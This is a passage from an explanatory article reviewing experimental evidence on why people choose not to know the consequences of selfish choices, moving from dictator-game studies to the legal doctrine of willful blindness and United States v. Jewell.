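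The model does not strictly require this result. Once people have committed themselves, they have no reason in the model to look or not to look, so the ignorance rate depends on their curiosity. Grossman and van der Weele acknowledge that this makes the prediction somewhat ambiguous, and they rely on other experiments in which people sought out useless information.

The model fits less well with another result, from the dictators who committed themselves. About 54% of them said they would choose selfishly if interests conflicted, compared with 35% of those who knew they faced a conflict. The model predicts the opposite, because a promise to be fair supports a good self-image and costs the dictator money only if interests turn out to conflict. The difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.194).

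The other experiment tested whether people would pay not to know. Dictators at Goethe University Frankfurt chose between €10 and €6 for themselves, while the recipient got €1 or €6. They had to click one button to see the recipient's payoffs or another to leave them hidden, so nobody could stay ignorant by doing nothing. Looking was free for some dictators and cost €0.50 for others. Another group had to pay €0.50 to stay ignorant.

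Charging for information more than doubled the ignorance rate, and charging for ignorance cut it by more than half. But 4 of the 33 dictators (12%) who had to pay for ignorance still chose it. This is hard to explain if people care only about outcomes, because such people would never pay to know less. However, a few participants in any experiment make mistakes, and these four could have chosen ignorance by mistake.

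Later work makes it less likely that people stay ignorant by mistake. Bénabou and Henkel describe an experiment in which Serra-Garcia and Szech gave participants an envelope that was equally likely to contain a $10 donation to charity or nothing. Participants could open it before deciding whether to give its contents to the charity or take about $2.50 for themselves. Slightly less than half left it closed when opening it was free, and about 30% did so even when keeping it closed cost them ten cents.

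The Frankfurt dictators also explained their choices in a questionnaire. Of the 11 who stayed ignorant when looking was free, three said they wanted to avoid a "bad conscience" and two wanted to avoid "having to be nice". These answers fit the theory. But three dictators who had looked and knowingly made the selfish choice claimed that they had not known. They can only have been trying to impress the experimenters, which suggests that anonymity did not completely remove their concern for what others think.

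### Duty and temptation

Economists have also explained why people avoid information without assuming an inner judge. Nyborg (2011), in *I don't want to hear about it*, considers consumers who want to fulfil their moral obligations. If they start out believing that a contribution does too little good to oblige them, they will pay to avoid learning otherwise. An earlier version (Nyborg 2008) contrasts them with people who enjoy the "warm glow" of doing good and will seek out information if it is cheap. Carrillo and Mariotti (2000), in *Strategic Ignorance as a Self-Disciplining Device*, leave morality out. They study a person whose preferences change over time and who can learn for free how much a present pleasure will harm him later. A man who abstains from smoking because he thinks it dangerous may decline to learn more, in case reassuring news leads his later self to smoke more than he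 now thinks wise. Carrillo and Mariotti prove that stopping early in this way can leave all of a person's successive selves better off than learning everything. In all three theories a person avoids a fact because of what he would do once he knew it, but Nyborg's consumer does so to escape a duty, whereas the man in the smoking example is trying to resist a temptation.

People can also use ignorance to give in to temptation. *Strategic self-ignorance* reports an experiment in which 58% of diners ignored free information about the calories in their meals, and those most at risk ate significantly more as a result. If they wronged anyone, it was their future selves.

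### What the model takes for granted

The model divides a person into two parts. One makes the decisions and knows how much he cares about others. The other does not know this and judges it from everything he learns and does. Grossman and van der Weele compare this second part to the imagined spectator in Adam Smith's moral philosophy, or to a future self who remembers the act but has forgotten the motive. Such forgetting is plausible over months or years, but less so over a half-hour laboratory session. A dictator who remembers that he skipped the button to keep a dollar does not need to infer his motive from what he did.

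The judge also knows how people of every type behave and draws the correct conclusion from each act. Bénabou and Henkel, however, think real people are at least partly naive about their own excuses. They cite research by Hamman, Loewenstein and Weber, in which people who used fairly transparent excuses did feel less responsible for the selfish outcomes they had caused. This doubt does not count against the basic idea, because a gullible judge would make ignorance an even better excuse, and Grossman and van der Weele show that the excuse can work even when the judge is not fooled.

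The model also has another equilibrium, in which all the social types look when looking is easy, because the judge thinks so badly of anyone who declines. The same preferences can therefore lead people either to avoid information or to seek it, and Grossman and van der Weele say that only evidence can settle which occurs. Their theory explains how chosen ignorance could work as an excuse, but finding a group of people who always looked would not easily have refuted it.

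A more specific problem is that the proof requires harm to be fairly likely. In the charity example, the equilibrium exists only if p is above 0.625. Below that, some people would read the report in the hope of learning that the gift was useless, and would keep their money even if they learned it was useful. Dictators in the standard experiment face even odds, which fall below this limit, though a different spread of θ could lower it. Raising p in the example also makes ignorance slightly more common, since the threshold rises from 0.358 when p is 0.8 to 0.368 when p is 0.9. Feiler's students, however, stayed ignorant more often when a conflict was unlikely. Nyborg's theory, in which people avoid information while their suspicions are too weak to oblige them, seems to fit those students better.

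The model also has trouble explaining the effect of defaults. In Grossman's experiment, dictators often stayed ignorant when ignorance was the default, but almost never when they had to click to stay ignorant. A dictator who ends up ignorant has learned and done the same things in both cases, so the model's judge should think the same of him. Bénabou and Henkel suggest that it is harder to think of oneself as altruistic after actively refusing information than after letting the chance to learn it pass. That is sensible, but it requires a judge who cares how the ignorance came about.

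Guilt might explain the behaviour more simply. Suppose a selfish choice causes 1 unit of guilt when there is an even chance that it does harm, and 3 units when harm is certain. A selfish person then expects 1.5 units of guilt if they look and only 1 if they don't. Grossman and van der Weele accept that feelings that rise this steeply could produce the same avoidance. Their Santa Barbara experiment gives some reason to doubt that guilt fully explains it. Seventeen of the dictators who had to commit themselves chose the higher payoff for themselves in both the harmful and the harmless case. Looking could only tell them whether they had hurt someone, so guilt should have made them avoid it, yet 71% of them looked.

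Grossman and Hua think that inattention, limited working memory and short-sighted reasoning may explain a sizable part of the ignorance in these experiments, and Exley and Kessler attribute only a minority of it to concern for image. The self-signalling model applies to people who understood the choice and saw what looking might commit them to, and we cannot tell from the ignorance rate alone how many participants did.

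## How much of this ignorance is sought as an excuse?

A dictator who has not looked at the recipient's payoffs has no reason to choose B, which pays him a dollar less and is no more likely to help the recipient. This is true whether he left the payoffs hidden to have an excuse for taking the extra dollar or overlooked the button that reveals them.

The selfish choices that follow ignorance therefore do not show why people stayed ignorant. *Evidence for multiple motivational accounts of willful ignorance in prosocial decision making* (tho Pesch, Baumert and Fiedler, 2026) raises this objection against the meta-analysis *Ignorance by Choice*, which inferred selfish motives partly from how selfishly people chose after staying ignorant.

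Many researchers have instead compared the ignorance rate with the share of people who choose selfishly when they know the payoffs. The gap, 18 points in the original experiment, seems to represent fair-minded people looking for an excuse. But Exley and Kessler (2023), in *Information Avoidance and Image Concerns*, point out that it can understate or overstate how many people seek one. It leaves out selfish people who would take A anyway but still prefer not to know whom they hurt. It also includes fair-minded people who stayed ignorant because they were lazy, confused or inattentive, and who then found that they could take the money without knowing that it hurt anyone.

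### Removing the decider's money

Exley and Kessler ran six studies with 6,421 people, most of them on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do short tasks for pay. Some played the standard game, usually for a tenth of the original payoffs. Others played a control version in which a stranger received the money that would have gone to the decider. The button, the hidden payoffs and the even odds of a conflict stayed the same.

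In the control version neither option pays the decider, so someone who wants to feel fair can look and then choose the fair option at no cost. Concern for image gives such a person no reason to avoid looking, though it might be a reason to look. Exley and Kessler therefore subtract the rate of ignorance in the control version from the rate in the standard game, and attribute only the difference to image.

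| Study | Ignorance rate, own money at stake | Ignorance rate, no money at stake | Share due to image | Share the older comparison would give |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (online) | 67% | 54% | 19% | 51% |
| 2 (online) | 72% | 55% | 24% | 56% |
| 3 (online) | 65% | 51% | 22% | 51% |
| 4 (students in a laboratory) | 62% | 41% | 34% | not measured |
| 5 (online) | 65% | 56% | 14% | 40% |
| 6 (online, ten times the stakes) | 73% | 52% | 29% | 55% |

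The average across the six studies, weighted by size, is about 23%. Each estimate is imprecise. In the first study, the difference of 13 points has a standard error of 5, so the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 5% to 34%. Exley and Kessler warn against relying on the exact percentages. An earlier version, Exley and Kessler (2021), covered only the first four studies and 4,626 people, and gave the range as at most 19% to 34%.

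Exley and Kessler also tested whether people pay less attention when none of the money is theirs, which would raise the ignorance rate in the control version and make image look less important than it is. They added a version to the fifth study in which the decider kept both amounts. Someone who looked could expect $1.05 on average, and someone who did not could expect 90 cents at best. Even so, 55% did not look, compared with 56% when two strangers got the money. The choices in this version also imply that the people who stayed ignorant split about evenly between A and B, although A was worth ten cents more on average, so they were probably just clicking through.

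Indifference could bias the estimate the other way. People who will choose A whatever they learn have no use for the information, and there are more of them when A pays the decider. In the first three studies, about 33% of people who knew of a conflict chose A when the extra money was theirs, compared with 12% to 19% when it went to a stranger. That gap is about as large as the gap in ignorance rates. Indifference is unlikely to explain all of the extra ignorance, because many of these people would have failed to look in either version, but it could explain a good part of it even if none of them cared about their image.

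### The same people in several games

Exley and Kessler compared separate groups, so they could not say which individuals were looking for an excuse. Tho Pesch and colleagues had the same people play several games over ten days. Their 878 participants, also from Mechanical Turk, made each of these choices once with all the payoffs visible and once with some hidden behind a button:

- **Self or charity:** one option paid the participant more and the other gave more to a charity. This is the standard game with a charity as the recipient.
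- **Two charities:** one option divided the money more fairly and the other gave more in total.
- **No trade-off:** one charity got a fixed sum, and the other got more from one option than from the other.

A person might want an excuse in the first game, but has no selfish act to excuse in the other two. Reluctance to make a hard choice could explain ignorance in the first two games, but not in the third, where anyone who looks can see which option is better. Tho Pesch and colleagues attribute the ignorance in that game to inattention.

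In the first game, 22.5% of participants stayed ignorant. The rate was 20.4% in the game with two charities, which is not significantly different, and 13.5% in the game with no trade-off. The option to stay ignorant also shifted choices by about 12 percentage points in both of the first two games. Such a shift in the standard game usually counts as evidence of excuse-seeking, but a nearly identical one occurred in the two-charity game, where participants had nothing to excuse.

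When their own money was at stake, 61% of people chose the charity both when they knew the payoffs and when they could avoid knowing, and 19% chose selfishly both times. About 17% gave when they knew the payoffs and kept the money when they could avoid knowing. The researchers call this group "moral wigglers", although about a quarter of them had looked at the payoffs before choosing selfishly. Another 3% did the reverse, giving only when the payoffs were hidden at first. No theory predicts this, so some of the 17% may also have switched for no particular reason.

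On a separate measure of how much people give up for others, the moral wigglers scored between the consistently generous and the consistently selfish. The self-signalling model predicts something similar, since its evaders care enough about others to give when informed but not enough to look.

Tho Pesch and colleagues then examined everyone who had stayed ignorant when their own money was at stake. About 41% of them looked in both other games, as one would expect of people who wanted an excuse. Another 19% also stayed ignorant when the trade-off was between two charities, but looked when there was no trade-off, which suggests they disliked hard choices. A third stayed ignorant in all three games and were probably inattentive or uninterested.

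But 43% of those who stayed ignorant only in the first game also chose selfishly when they knew the payoffs. They may have wanted to avoid feeling bad or had no use for the information. Leaving them out reduces the share of ignorance that looks like excuse-seeking to 21%. Exley and Kessler's subtraction, applied to the same data, gives 9%.

The two methods disagree partly because some people stayed ignorant only when choosing between two charities. They made up 16% of everyone who ever stayed ignorant, compared with 30% who did so only when their own money was at stake, so the subtraction cancels out about half of the apparent excuse-seekers. The cancellation is correct if the 16% were careless once, because a similar number must have been careless only when their own money was at stake. But they were more generous than average, and Pesch and colleagues suggest that some may have wanted to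 leave a choice between two good causes to chance. If so, the subtraction removes real excuse-seekers, and 9% is too low.

These percentages may not carry over to other groups. People who dropped out were less generous and less conscientious than those who stayed, and participants looked more often in later rounds. The researchers also inferred motives from patterns of single choices, so one careless click could misclassify a participant.

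### Those who look are more generous

The best evidence that some people seek ignorance as an excuse is that those who choose to look are more generous than those who are simply told, as the self-signalling model predicts. If people overlooked the button at random, the two groups would be equally generous. *Why Some People Choose Not to Know*, a Scientific American article by Vu and Leib, who also co-wrote the meta-analysis, reports that people who clicked the button were seven percentage points more likely to make the altruistic choice than those who were told. They reason that if people look because they want to do right, others must avoid looking at least partly to shield themselves from their own judgment.

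The comparison rules out pure accident, but it does not show that people wanted an excuse. Selfish people have less use for the information and would look less often even if they had no conscience to protect. In the meta-analysis's words, quoted by the British Psychological Society, people stay ignorant "at least partially" to have an excuse.

The same figures give a rough idea of who stayed ignorant. When experimenters told people the consequences, 55% chose altruistically. Among the 60% of participants who chose to look, the share was seven points higher, at 62%, so they account for about 37 of the 55 points. If choosing to look does not itself make people more generous, the other 18 points come from the 40% who did not look, which means about 45% of them would have been generous if told. That 45% either wanted an excuse or were not paying attention, and the meta-analysis cannot separate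 the two.

*Inconvenient truths* (2014) reports an experiment in which ignorance was more common when the fair option cost the decider more. Inattentive people should not react to the cost, so some participants must have thought about what they might learn. Again, though, a higher cost also leaves more people with no use for the information. The amount the recipient stood to gain had little effect, which is odd if people were weighing the information's value.

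### Inattention and hard choices

Exley and Kessler tested the role of inattention by changing how people declined to look. In the usual design, participants can skip the information by going straight to A or B. In an active-choice version, they first had to say whether they wanted to see the payoffs. The researchers also removed any conflict and any need for an excuse by paying the first person the same under both options. With these payoffs, requiring an active choice cut the ignorance rate from 47% to 25% when one payoff was the decider's own, and from 45% to 20% when both went to strangers.

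This changes how to read Grossman's finding that people rarely stay ignorant when they have to click to do so. Bénabou and Henkel trace it to self-image, but the same kind of change has a large effect even when self-image gives people no reason to refuse information. In the standard game, which does involve a conflict, requiring an active choice reduced ignorance from 65% to 21%. Grossman and Hua report another experiment in which people looked much more often when they were asked about information on a separate screen from the payoff choice, although Grossman had earlier found almost no difference between one screen and two.

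Inattention does not fully explain this ignorance. When Exley and Kessler showed people payoffs under which option A was better for both recipients, or for both the decider and the recipient, 97% chose A. These participants could read a table and cared enough to pick the better option, but many of them did not take an extra step to get the table.

Some people also seem to avoid hard choices even when their own money is not at stake. In the control version, where two strangers received the money, 54% stayed ignorant when the strangers' interests might conflict, compared with 44% when they could not. The difference suggests a modest aversion to trading one person's interests against another's. It could also reflect a dislike of bad news, because when conflict was possible, one of the two cases offered worse payoffs than the other.

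### Time pressure

Jarke-Neuert and Lohse (2022), in *I'm in a hurry, I don't want to know!*, expected a deadline to make ignorance easier to justify, because people could tell themselves they had no time to look. They gave German students a choice between €8 for themselves and an equal split of €5 each, with the other person's payoffs hidden. Some students had unlimited time, while others lost €1 if they took more than eight seconds.

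The deadline cut the share of students who looked from 58% to 26% and raised the share who took the €8 from 66% to 87%. Hurrying alone did not seem to make students more selfish. When they could see that the €8 would leave the other person with €2, 53% took it without a deadline and 59% took it with one, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Jarke-Neuert and Lohse then tested their explanation by reversing the game. In an online experiment, they showed deciders the other person's payoffs and hid the deciders' own. Not knowing their own payoffs could not give deciders an excuse for a selfish choice, yet the deadline again reduced the share who looked, from 67% to 29%, compared with a fall from 73% to 38% in the standard version. They concluded that people in a hurry avoid information because they do not want to spend time settling a conflict between their own interests and someone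 else's.

That explanation fits better than the excuse the researchers had expected to find, though it is hard to distinguish from haste. They argue that clicking takes very little time, since students who clicked under the deadline typically did so within about two seconds. But someone with eight seconds may still skip the hidden numbers because there is no time to read them.

### The order of the payoffs

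If people stay ignorant to have an excuse, it should not matter whether they see their own payoffs before or after deciding whether to look at the other person's. Either way, they know from the start that one option will pay them more, and they can foresee that knowing the other person's payoffs might make that option awkward to take.

In *First Show Me the Money*, an early draft by Moradi and Nesterov (2017), 66% of students in Berlin chose to look at the recipient's payoffs after seeing their own, compared with 85% when they had to decide before seeing their own. But the abstract of a later version, *Moral Wiggle Room Reverted*, reports the opposite effect, with people more likely to avoid information when they do not yet know which option is in their interest. An effect in either direction would suggest that people do not plan their ignorance very far ahead, but this evidence is weak because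 the two versions conflict.

### Norms that depend on what one knows

People may also avoid information because of how they understand their obligations. Spiekermann and Weiss, whose work Grossman and Hua cite, propose that some people think a norm of fairness binds them only according to what they believe. Such a person would think it wrong to take an extra dollar knowing that it costs someone else four, but acceptable if taking it is just as likely to help the other person. If he doesn't find out which is true, he can take the dollar and still follow the norm as he understands it. Someone who thinks the norm applies to what actually happens has to find out to comply.

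Rabin (1995) had earlier modelled morality as a constraint on pursuing self-interest rather than as a wish to help others. People who treat morality this way have a reason to avoid evidence that would tighten the constraint, just as a taxpayer might avoid asking whether a deduction is legal.

Grossman and Hua report that people's beliefs about what others do and approve of can affect how often they look. This gives some support to the idea that people avoid information to evade a norm, but they add that conformity or concern for image could produce the same results. Exley and Kessler's experiments cannot separate these motives either, because removing the decider's financial stake removes both the temptation to evade a norm and the threat to self-image. Their estimate of 14% to 34% is therefore better read as covering all ignorance that serves self-interest in this way, whether the person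 wants to avoid a bad self-image, guilt or a duty.

### Ignorance that favours someone else

*Selective ignorance?* (2026) reports two studies, with 500 participants in all, in which people who avoided information about their own payoffs made more generous choices. Those who avoided information about the other person's payoffs made less generous ones.

Someone who wants to help, but suspects that the cost would put him off, might avoid learning the cost to commit himself to helping. Jarke-Neuert and Lohse suggest this motive for their reversed game, in which a third of deciders left their own payoffs hidden even without a deadline. Of those deciders, 86% chose the option that was better for the other person. Jarke-Neuert and Lohse note that Kandul and Ritov found a similar share, about 29%, who avoided learning their own payoffs.

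But the problem of inference applies here too. Someone who has seen only the other person's payoffs, and has even odds of earning more from either option, has no reason to choose the one that is worse for the other person. He will look generous even if he just didn't bother to click to see his own payoffs. Grossman and Hua accept that some people use ignorance to commit themselves to kindness, but call it rare and fragile, because small changes in framing or incentives often make it disappear. In Jarke-Neuert and Lohse's online experiment, when there was no deadline, 33% of one group left their own payoffs hidden and 27% of another left the other person's hidden. The groups had only 66 and 51 people, so the difference means little, but it gives no sign that wanting an excuse added to the ignorance.

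### The strategic share

About a quarter of the ignorance in these games is probably strategic. Exley and Kessler's average of 23% is close to tho Pesch and colleagues' 21%, although their methods differ and each has biases of unknown size. The lowest estimate, 9%, comes from subtraction in the several-games study. The highest defensible figure from that study is 41%, which counts everyone who stayed ignorant only when their own money was at stake, including people who would have been selfish anyway.

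In the meta-analysis, 40% of participants stay ignorant. If a quarter of them do so to have an excuse, they make up about one in ten of all participants. That is fewer than the one in six who seem to be generous when informed and selfish when able to avoid knowing, and inattention could explain the difference.

Excuse-seeking may account for a larger share of ignorance among people who are paying attention. Exley and Kessler's largest estimate, 34%, came from students who took part in person, though there were only 222 of them. Most of the other estimates come from online workers, who may have been less attentive. In one study, more than half of them did not click a button that would have earned them an extra 15 cents.

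## Do other people accept the excuse, and what makes people look?

In most of these experiments, nobody could punish the dictator. Bartling, Engl and Weber (2014), in *Does willful ignorance deflect punishment?*, added a third party who could. Before choosing, the dictator could look at the recipient's payoffs or leave them hidden. The third party then saw what the dictator had done and how much each person got, and decided whether to punish.

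Dictators who had not looked received less punishment from third parties for an unfair outcome than dictators who had looked. When the outcome was not unfair, they received more. The working-paper version, *Does Willful Ignorance Deflect Punishment?* (2013), concludes that ignorance can deflect blame for a bad result, but that people also punish the ignorance itself, whatever the result. The inner judge in the self-signalling model ranks people in the same order.

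Not looking therefore doesn't always protect a selfish dictator. Suppose third parties take $3 from a dictator who knowingly harms the recipient, $1.50 from one who does so in ignorance, $0.50 from one whose ignorance turns out to be harmless, and nothing from one who looks and finds no conflict. These invented amounts follow the pattern that Bartling and colleagues found. If the chance of a conflict is 50%, a dictator who will take the money anyway expects to lose $1.50 if he looks and $1 if he doesn't. If the chance is only 20%, he expects to lose $0.60 if he looks and $0.70 if he doesn't.

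### When the other person can refuse

The economist Thomas Schelling argued that ignorance can be a strength in bargaining, because the better-informed side has to make the concessions that prevent a breakdown. For example, a pedestrian who stares at the ground makes everyone else step aside. Conrads and Irlenbusch tested this idea with 592 participants in Cologne in *Strategic Ignorance in Bargaining* (2011). They used nearly the same payoffs as the original dictator game, but let the recipient, now called the responder, reject the offer and leave both people with nothing.

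Responders always knew whether their interests conflicted with the proposer's. When there was a conflict, option A gave the proposer €6 and the responder €1, while option B gave the responder €5 and the proposer slightly less. Responders said whether they would accept each option, and their answers for option A depended on what they knew about the proposer.

| What the responder knew about the proposer | Would accept €1 |
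|---|---|
| Could not have known about the conflict | 15 of 16 (94%) |
| Knew about it without having to ask | 11 of 16 (69%) |
| Chose to find out | 14 of 35 (40%) |
| Chose not to find out | 7 of 12 (58%) |
| Tried to find out and succeeded, when attempts could fail | 8 of 20 (40%) |
| Did not know, by choice or because the attempt failed | 21 of 31 (68%) |
| Might or might not have looked | 8 of 16 (50%) |

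Responders seem to have been somewhat more lenient toward proposers who chose not to know, since 58% would accept a bad offer from them and 40% would accept one made knowingly. With so few responders, that difference could easily be chance (p = 0.33). Better evidence comes from asking the 35 responders who faced a knowing proposer what they would have done if the proposer had stayed ignorant. Acceptances rose from 14 to 21 (p = 0.016), although the question was hypothetical and nothing was at stake in the answer. The excuse worked better when the proposer might have tried to find out and failed.

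Responders were also harsher on proposers who had asked about the conflict, accepting the bad offer 40% of the time, compared with 69% when proposers knew about the conflict automatically. This gives anyone who might be tempted by the selfish option a reason not to ask.

Some proposers stayed ignorant to have this excuse. One wrote, "I did not reveal to have an excuse for offering option A". But they overestimated how often it would work. Of the 23 who chose ignorance when responders could see that choice, 19 (83%) expected responders to accept a bad offer from an ignorant proposer, but only 58% of responders did. Proposers could also have expected to earn more in a conflict by looking. An ignorant proposer who offered A could expect 58% of €6, or about €3.50, while one who looked and offered B could expect nearly €5, because responders accepted B every time in the two versions where proposers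 had no choice about knowing.

When responders could see whether the proposer had looked, 24% of proposers stayed ignorant, compared with 12% when responders could not see this. If people stayed ignorant only to protect their self-image, hiding their choice from responders should have made no difference. However, the 12% is only four people, so this is weak evidence that proposers cared what responders would think.

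### What people infer from a refusal to look

The same ranking appears in studies where people judge stories instead of playing for money. Kirfel, Gerstenberg and Zultan (2025) review this work in *A framework for blaming willful ignorance* and find that people blame the willfully ignorant less than those who knew, but more than those whose ignorance was unintentional. They think that when someone refuses to look, observers draw conclusions about what he suspected, what he would have done if informed, and what he is like.

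Kirfel and Hannikainen found that participants thought defendants who had avoided the facts knew more about their part in a crime than unsuspecting defendants did. Participants also expected willfully ignorant defendants to steal in a money-sharing task and unsuspecting ones to share equally. In another experiment, participants read about a chief executive who launched a harmful product without knowing of the harm. They thought he was more likely to have launched it even if he had known of the harm when he had chosen not to know. When the experimenters specified what he would have done had he known, it mattered less to participants whether his ignorance was deliberate.

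Kovacevic and colleagues, whom the review cites, found that people blame a willfully ignorant person less when the information was costly to get, presumably because the cost gives him an innocent reason for not having it. People also hold someone less responsible if he wanted to know but remained ignorant.

Observers who suspect that an ignorant person would have done the same thing knowingly are right about half the time. In Cologne, 12 of the 23 proposers who chose ignorance said they would have made the selfish offer if they had known of the conflict, whereas only 3 of the 35 who looked and found a conflict made it. Figures from the meta-analysis similarly imply that about 45% of people who stay ignorant would have been generous if told.

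### Changing the button

In Grossman's *Strategic Ignorance and the Robustness of Social Preferences*, 45% of dictators stayed ignorant when they had to click to learn the payoffs, and 3% did when they had to click to stay ignorant. When they had to click for either choice, 25% stayed ignorant.

Attention probably explains much of the fall from 45% to 25%, since Exley and Kessler found a similar fall when people had no selfish act to excuse. The fall from 25% to 3% could reflect two effects that Grossman's design cannot separate. When information is the default, careless people receive it without asking, and people who want to stay ignorant have to refuse it openly, which may spoil the excuse, as Bénabou and Henkel suggest. Requiring an active choice doesn't always keep ignorance low, since about half of Larson and Capra's dictators still stayed ignorant.

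Grossman, Hua and colleagues had trouble producing strategic ignorance at all in *Unwillingly Informed* (2025), a working paper published in a journal in 2026. Their first attempt, in 2022, asked dictators about the information on one screen and about the money on the next. Its public registration, *Strategic Ignorance in the Presence of Bystanders* (2022), calls it a "failed replication". Selfish choices were more common among the 116 pairs when the payoffs were hidden, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.148), and about half of the people recruited had dropped out before the experiment began.

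The revised plan, *Strategic Ignorance with Third-Party Information Provision* (2023), then changed the design to encourage ignorance. It put both decisions on one screen, avoided highlighting the option to look, and kept the instructions brief enough to require some mental effort. It also added attention checks. This time about 70% of dictators stayed ignorant, and putting the two decisions on separate screens cut that to about 30%.

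Looking was free and optional on both layouts. The simplest explanation for the difference is that people notice a question more when it has its own screen. Skipping a question on its own screen may also feel more like a refusal, which would weaken the excuse. Grossman and Hua leave open whether effort, attention or the prominence of the choice is responsible. The 70% is a poor guide to how often people avoid information elsewhere, because the researchers designed the screen to make avoidance easy.

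### Being told anyway

The experiment mainly tested what happens when someone else supplies the information. A third participant, the informer, decided whether to show the payoffs to a dictator who had not asked to see them. The informer earned the same either way. In the single-screen version, dictators learned about the informer only after making their decisions, and could then change their choice of A or B.

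Almost half of the dictators avoided the information but received it anyway from an informer. If about 70% avoided it in total, roughly two-thirds of the informers must have chosen to tell. Bilén, Ekström and Iversen (2025) have registered a study, *On the acceptance of information avoidance*, of when Americans would require other people to be informed. It is due to end in 2027.

When informers gave dictators the information against their will, most of those dictators changed their choice to benefit the recipient, even at a cost to themselves. This presumably refers to those who discovered a conflict, because A is already better for both people when interests align. These dictators cared about the recipient, so they had something to gain from looking. But switching doesn't show that they had wanted an excuse, because a fair-minded person who had carelessly skipped the button would also have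 switched. Forcing the information on people is still useful in practice, since it works whether they were avoiding it or were just careless.

A better test is to warn people in advance, because someone who wants ignorance as an excuse has less reason to avoid information that another person will probably supply anyway. In the separate-screen version, some dictators knew about the informer before deciding whether to look, but they looked no more often than the others. Lind, Nyborg and Pauls (2018), in *Save the planet or close your eyes?*, had found that a warning reduced ignorance in a game where the recipient was a carbon-offset charity. There, 22% of dictators stayed ignorant when they decided alone, compared with 6% when they knew that someone else could inform them.

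The two results are hard to reconcile. Perhaps few of the dictators who still skipped the information on a separate screen wanted an excuse. Some may also have seen no need to ask for information the informer was likely to give them. Until someone separates these possibilities, we can't tell whether the prospect of being told makes people look.

Informers met little hostility. Grossman and colleagues let some dictators give the informer a small bonus at the experimenters' expense, and most did, though those who had received unwelcome news were more likely to withhold the bonus. A free bonus is a weak test of gratitude, and an employee who brings bad news to a manager has more to lose than these informers did.

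Outside the laboratory, people can often choose who informs them. In *The social construction of ignorance*, Soraperra, van der Weele and colleagues (2023) created a market in which advisers who knew the ethical consequences of a decision competed for clients. According to the summary in the plan for the informer experiment, about a quarter of the decision makers were averse to information and sought out advisers who would suppress it. Competition among advisers therefore left people about as ignorant, and as selfish, as when they decided for themselves whether to look. Seeking out such an adviser takes more thought than overlooking a button, so inattention is a less plausible explanation here than in the standard game. The result also suggests that an informer does little good if the people who most need the information can go to someone else.

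### What other people do

People may also look because they think others do. Hua (2025), in *I Didn't Know Either*, tested this with 1,020 Americans recruited online. They first guessed how many dictators in earlier experiments had looked at the payoffs. Hua then told one group that 10% of dictators in a similar study had stayed ignorant, told a second group 30% and a third 70%, and gave a fourth group no figure. All three figures came from real experiments.

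Participants who saw the 70% figure were 8 percentage points more likely to stay ignorant than those who saw the 30% figure, and 12 points more likely than those who saw the 10% figure. Hua concludes that messages about what others do could reduce avoidance. But Hua's totals imply that roughly 44%, 36% and 32% of the groups that saw 70%, 30% and 10% stayed ignorant, compared with 32% of the group that saw no figure. So hearing that most people look did not reduce ignorance, while hearing that most people don't look seems to have increased it.

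Telling participants that nearly everyone looks may have made a minority of them more likely to look. About a fifth of participants had guessed that at least half of dictators stayed ignorant. Without a message, 63% of this group stayed ignorant themselves, compared with 22% of everyone else. Members of the group who were told that the true figure was 10% were about 20 percentage points less likely to avoid seeing the payoffs than the rest of the group.

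Conformity explains these results better than a search for excuses. Participants who knew they would have to decide guessed nearly the same ignorance rate as those who did not yet know (p = 0.75). If people wanted to believe that everyone avoids information, those who knew should have guessed higher. The 70% figure also made participants more likely to think others would find ignorance acceptable, but did not change how acceptable they found it themselves.

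The guessing task may have had a larger effect than the messages. Hua notes that two other studies with similar online participants found ignorance rates above 60%, about twice the rate in the group that received no message. Guessing what others do might remind people that looking is the decent thing, which would make it harder to treat ignorance as innocent. Or it might just make them think about the button. Hua cannot tell which, because every participant guessed. Hua also let participants practise on the decision screen and removed anyone who failed the comprehension questions three times, so those who remained may have been unusually attentive.

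An explicit rule can instead discourage people from looking. *Norms as obligations* (Hoeft, 2022) reports an online dictator game in which some payoffs were hidden. Whatever the rule told them to do, people given an authoritative rule followed it without searching for information that they considered important when there was no rule. They had no evident need for an excuse, since they were doing as the rule required. But someone who stops looking once he has a rule will also fail to notice when following it does harm.

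## When does the law treat deliberate ignorance as knowledge?

The third parties in Bartling, Engl and Weber's experiment could punish a dictator less for choosing not to look than for knowingly doing harm. A criminal jury usually can't adjust its verdict in this way, because many offences cover only people who act "knowingly". A defendant who avoided the crucial fact is either guilty of the same crime as someone who knew it or not guilty of that crime.

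Under the doctrine of willful blindness, a jury can treat a defendant who deliberately avoided learning a fact as if he had known it, and convict him. Child (2021), in *Knowledge by Any Other Name*, describes it as a rule of criminal law across the common-law countries, whose legal systems descend from England's. In the United States, according to Simons, federal prosecutors have used it in cases of drug smuggling, fraud, money laundering, tax evasion and failure to pay child support. State courts rely on it less often, and North Carolina's reject it. Judges usually defend it by arguing that avoiding a fact is as blameworthy as knowing it, which philosophers dispute. They also have a practical reason, since knowledge is hard to prove and a clever defendant could otherwise escape conviction by making sure he never had it.

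### From Sleep to Jewell

Lawyers usually trace the doctrine to Regina v. Sleep, an English case of 1861. Sleep was an ironmonger who had shipped a cask of copper, some of which carried the broad arrow, a mark of government property. Possessing such goods was a crime, but the appeal judges overturned his conviction because the jury had not found that he knew about the mark. One of the judges, Willes, noted that the jury had not found that Sleep willfully shut his eyes to the mark either, which suggested that doing so would have been enough to convict him. Wilson's *The Doctrine of Wilful Blindness* finds the idea in earlier forgery cases, from the 1820s and 1830s.

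English judges then had to separate people who avoid a fact from people who merely fail to discover it. In 1921 Lord Sumner said that a man who drops a subject because it is troublesome or dull is really ignorant of it. But if he already has the gist and avoids the details for fear that they would undermine his denials, Sumner called his ignorance "a mere affectation and disguise". Thirty years later another judge, Devlin, said that someone who neglects to make inquiries has only constructive knowledge, meaning that he should have known, and that constructive knowledge generally has no place in criminal law.

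The leading American case is *United States v. Jewell* (1976), decided by the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. Charles Jewell and a friend were in a bar in Tijuana when a stranger offered to sell them marijuana. When they declined, he offered $100 for driving a car back to Los Angeles. The friend refused because it "didn't sound right", but Jewell accepted. According to a drug agent, Jewell said he had thought there was probably something illegal in the car, so he looked in the glove box, under the front seat and in the trunk. He found nothing and assumed that the people at the border wouldn't either. He had noticed a space in the trunk but did not investigate it. The space was a secret compartment containing 110 pounds of marijuana.

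Jewell testified that he did not know about the drugs. The trial judge told the jurors they could still convict him of knowingly importing and possessing them if his ignorance was "solely and entirely" the result of a conscious purpose to avoid learning the truth. The jury convicted him, and the appeals court upheld the verdict.

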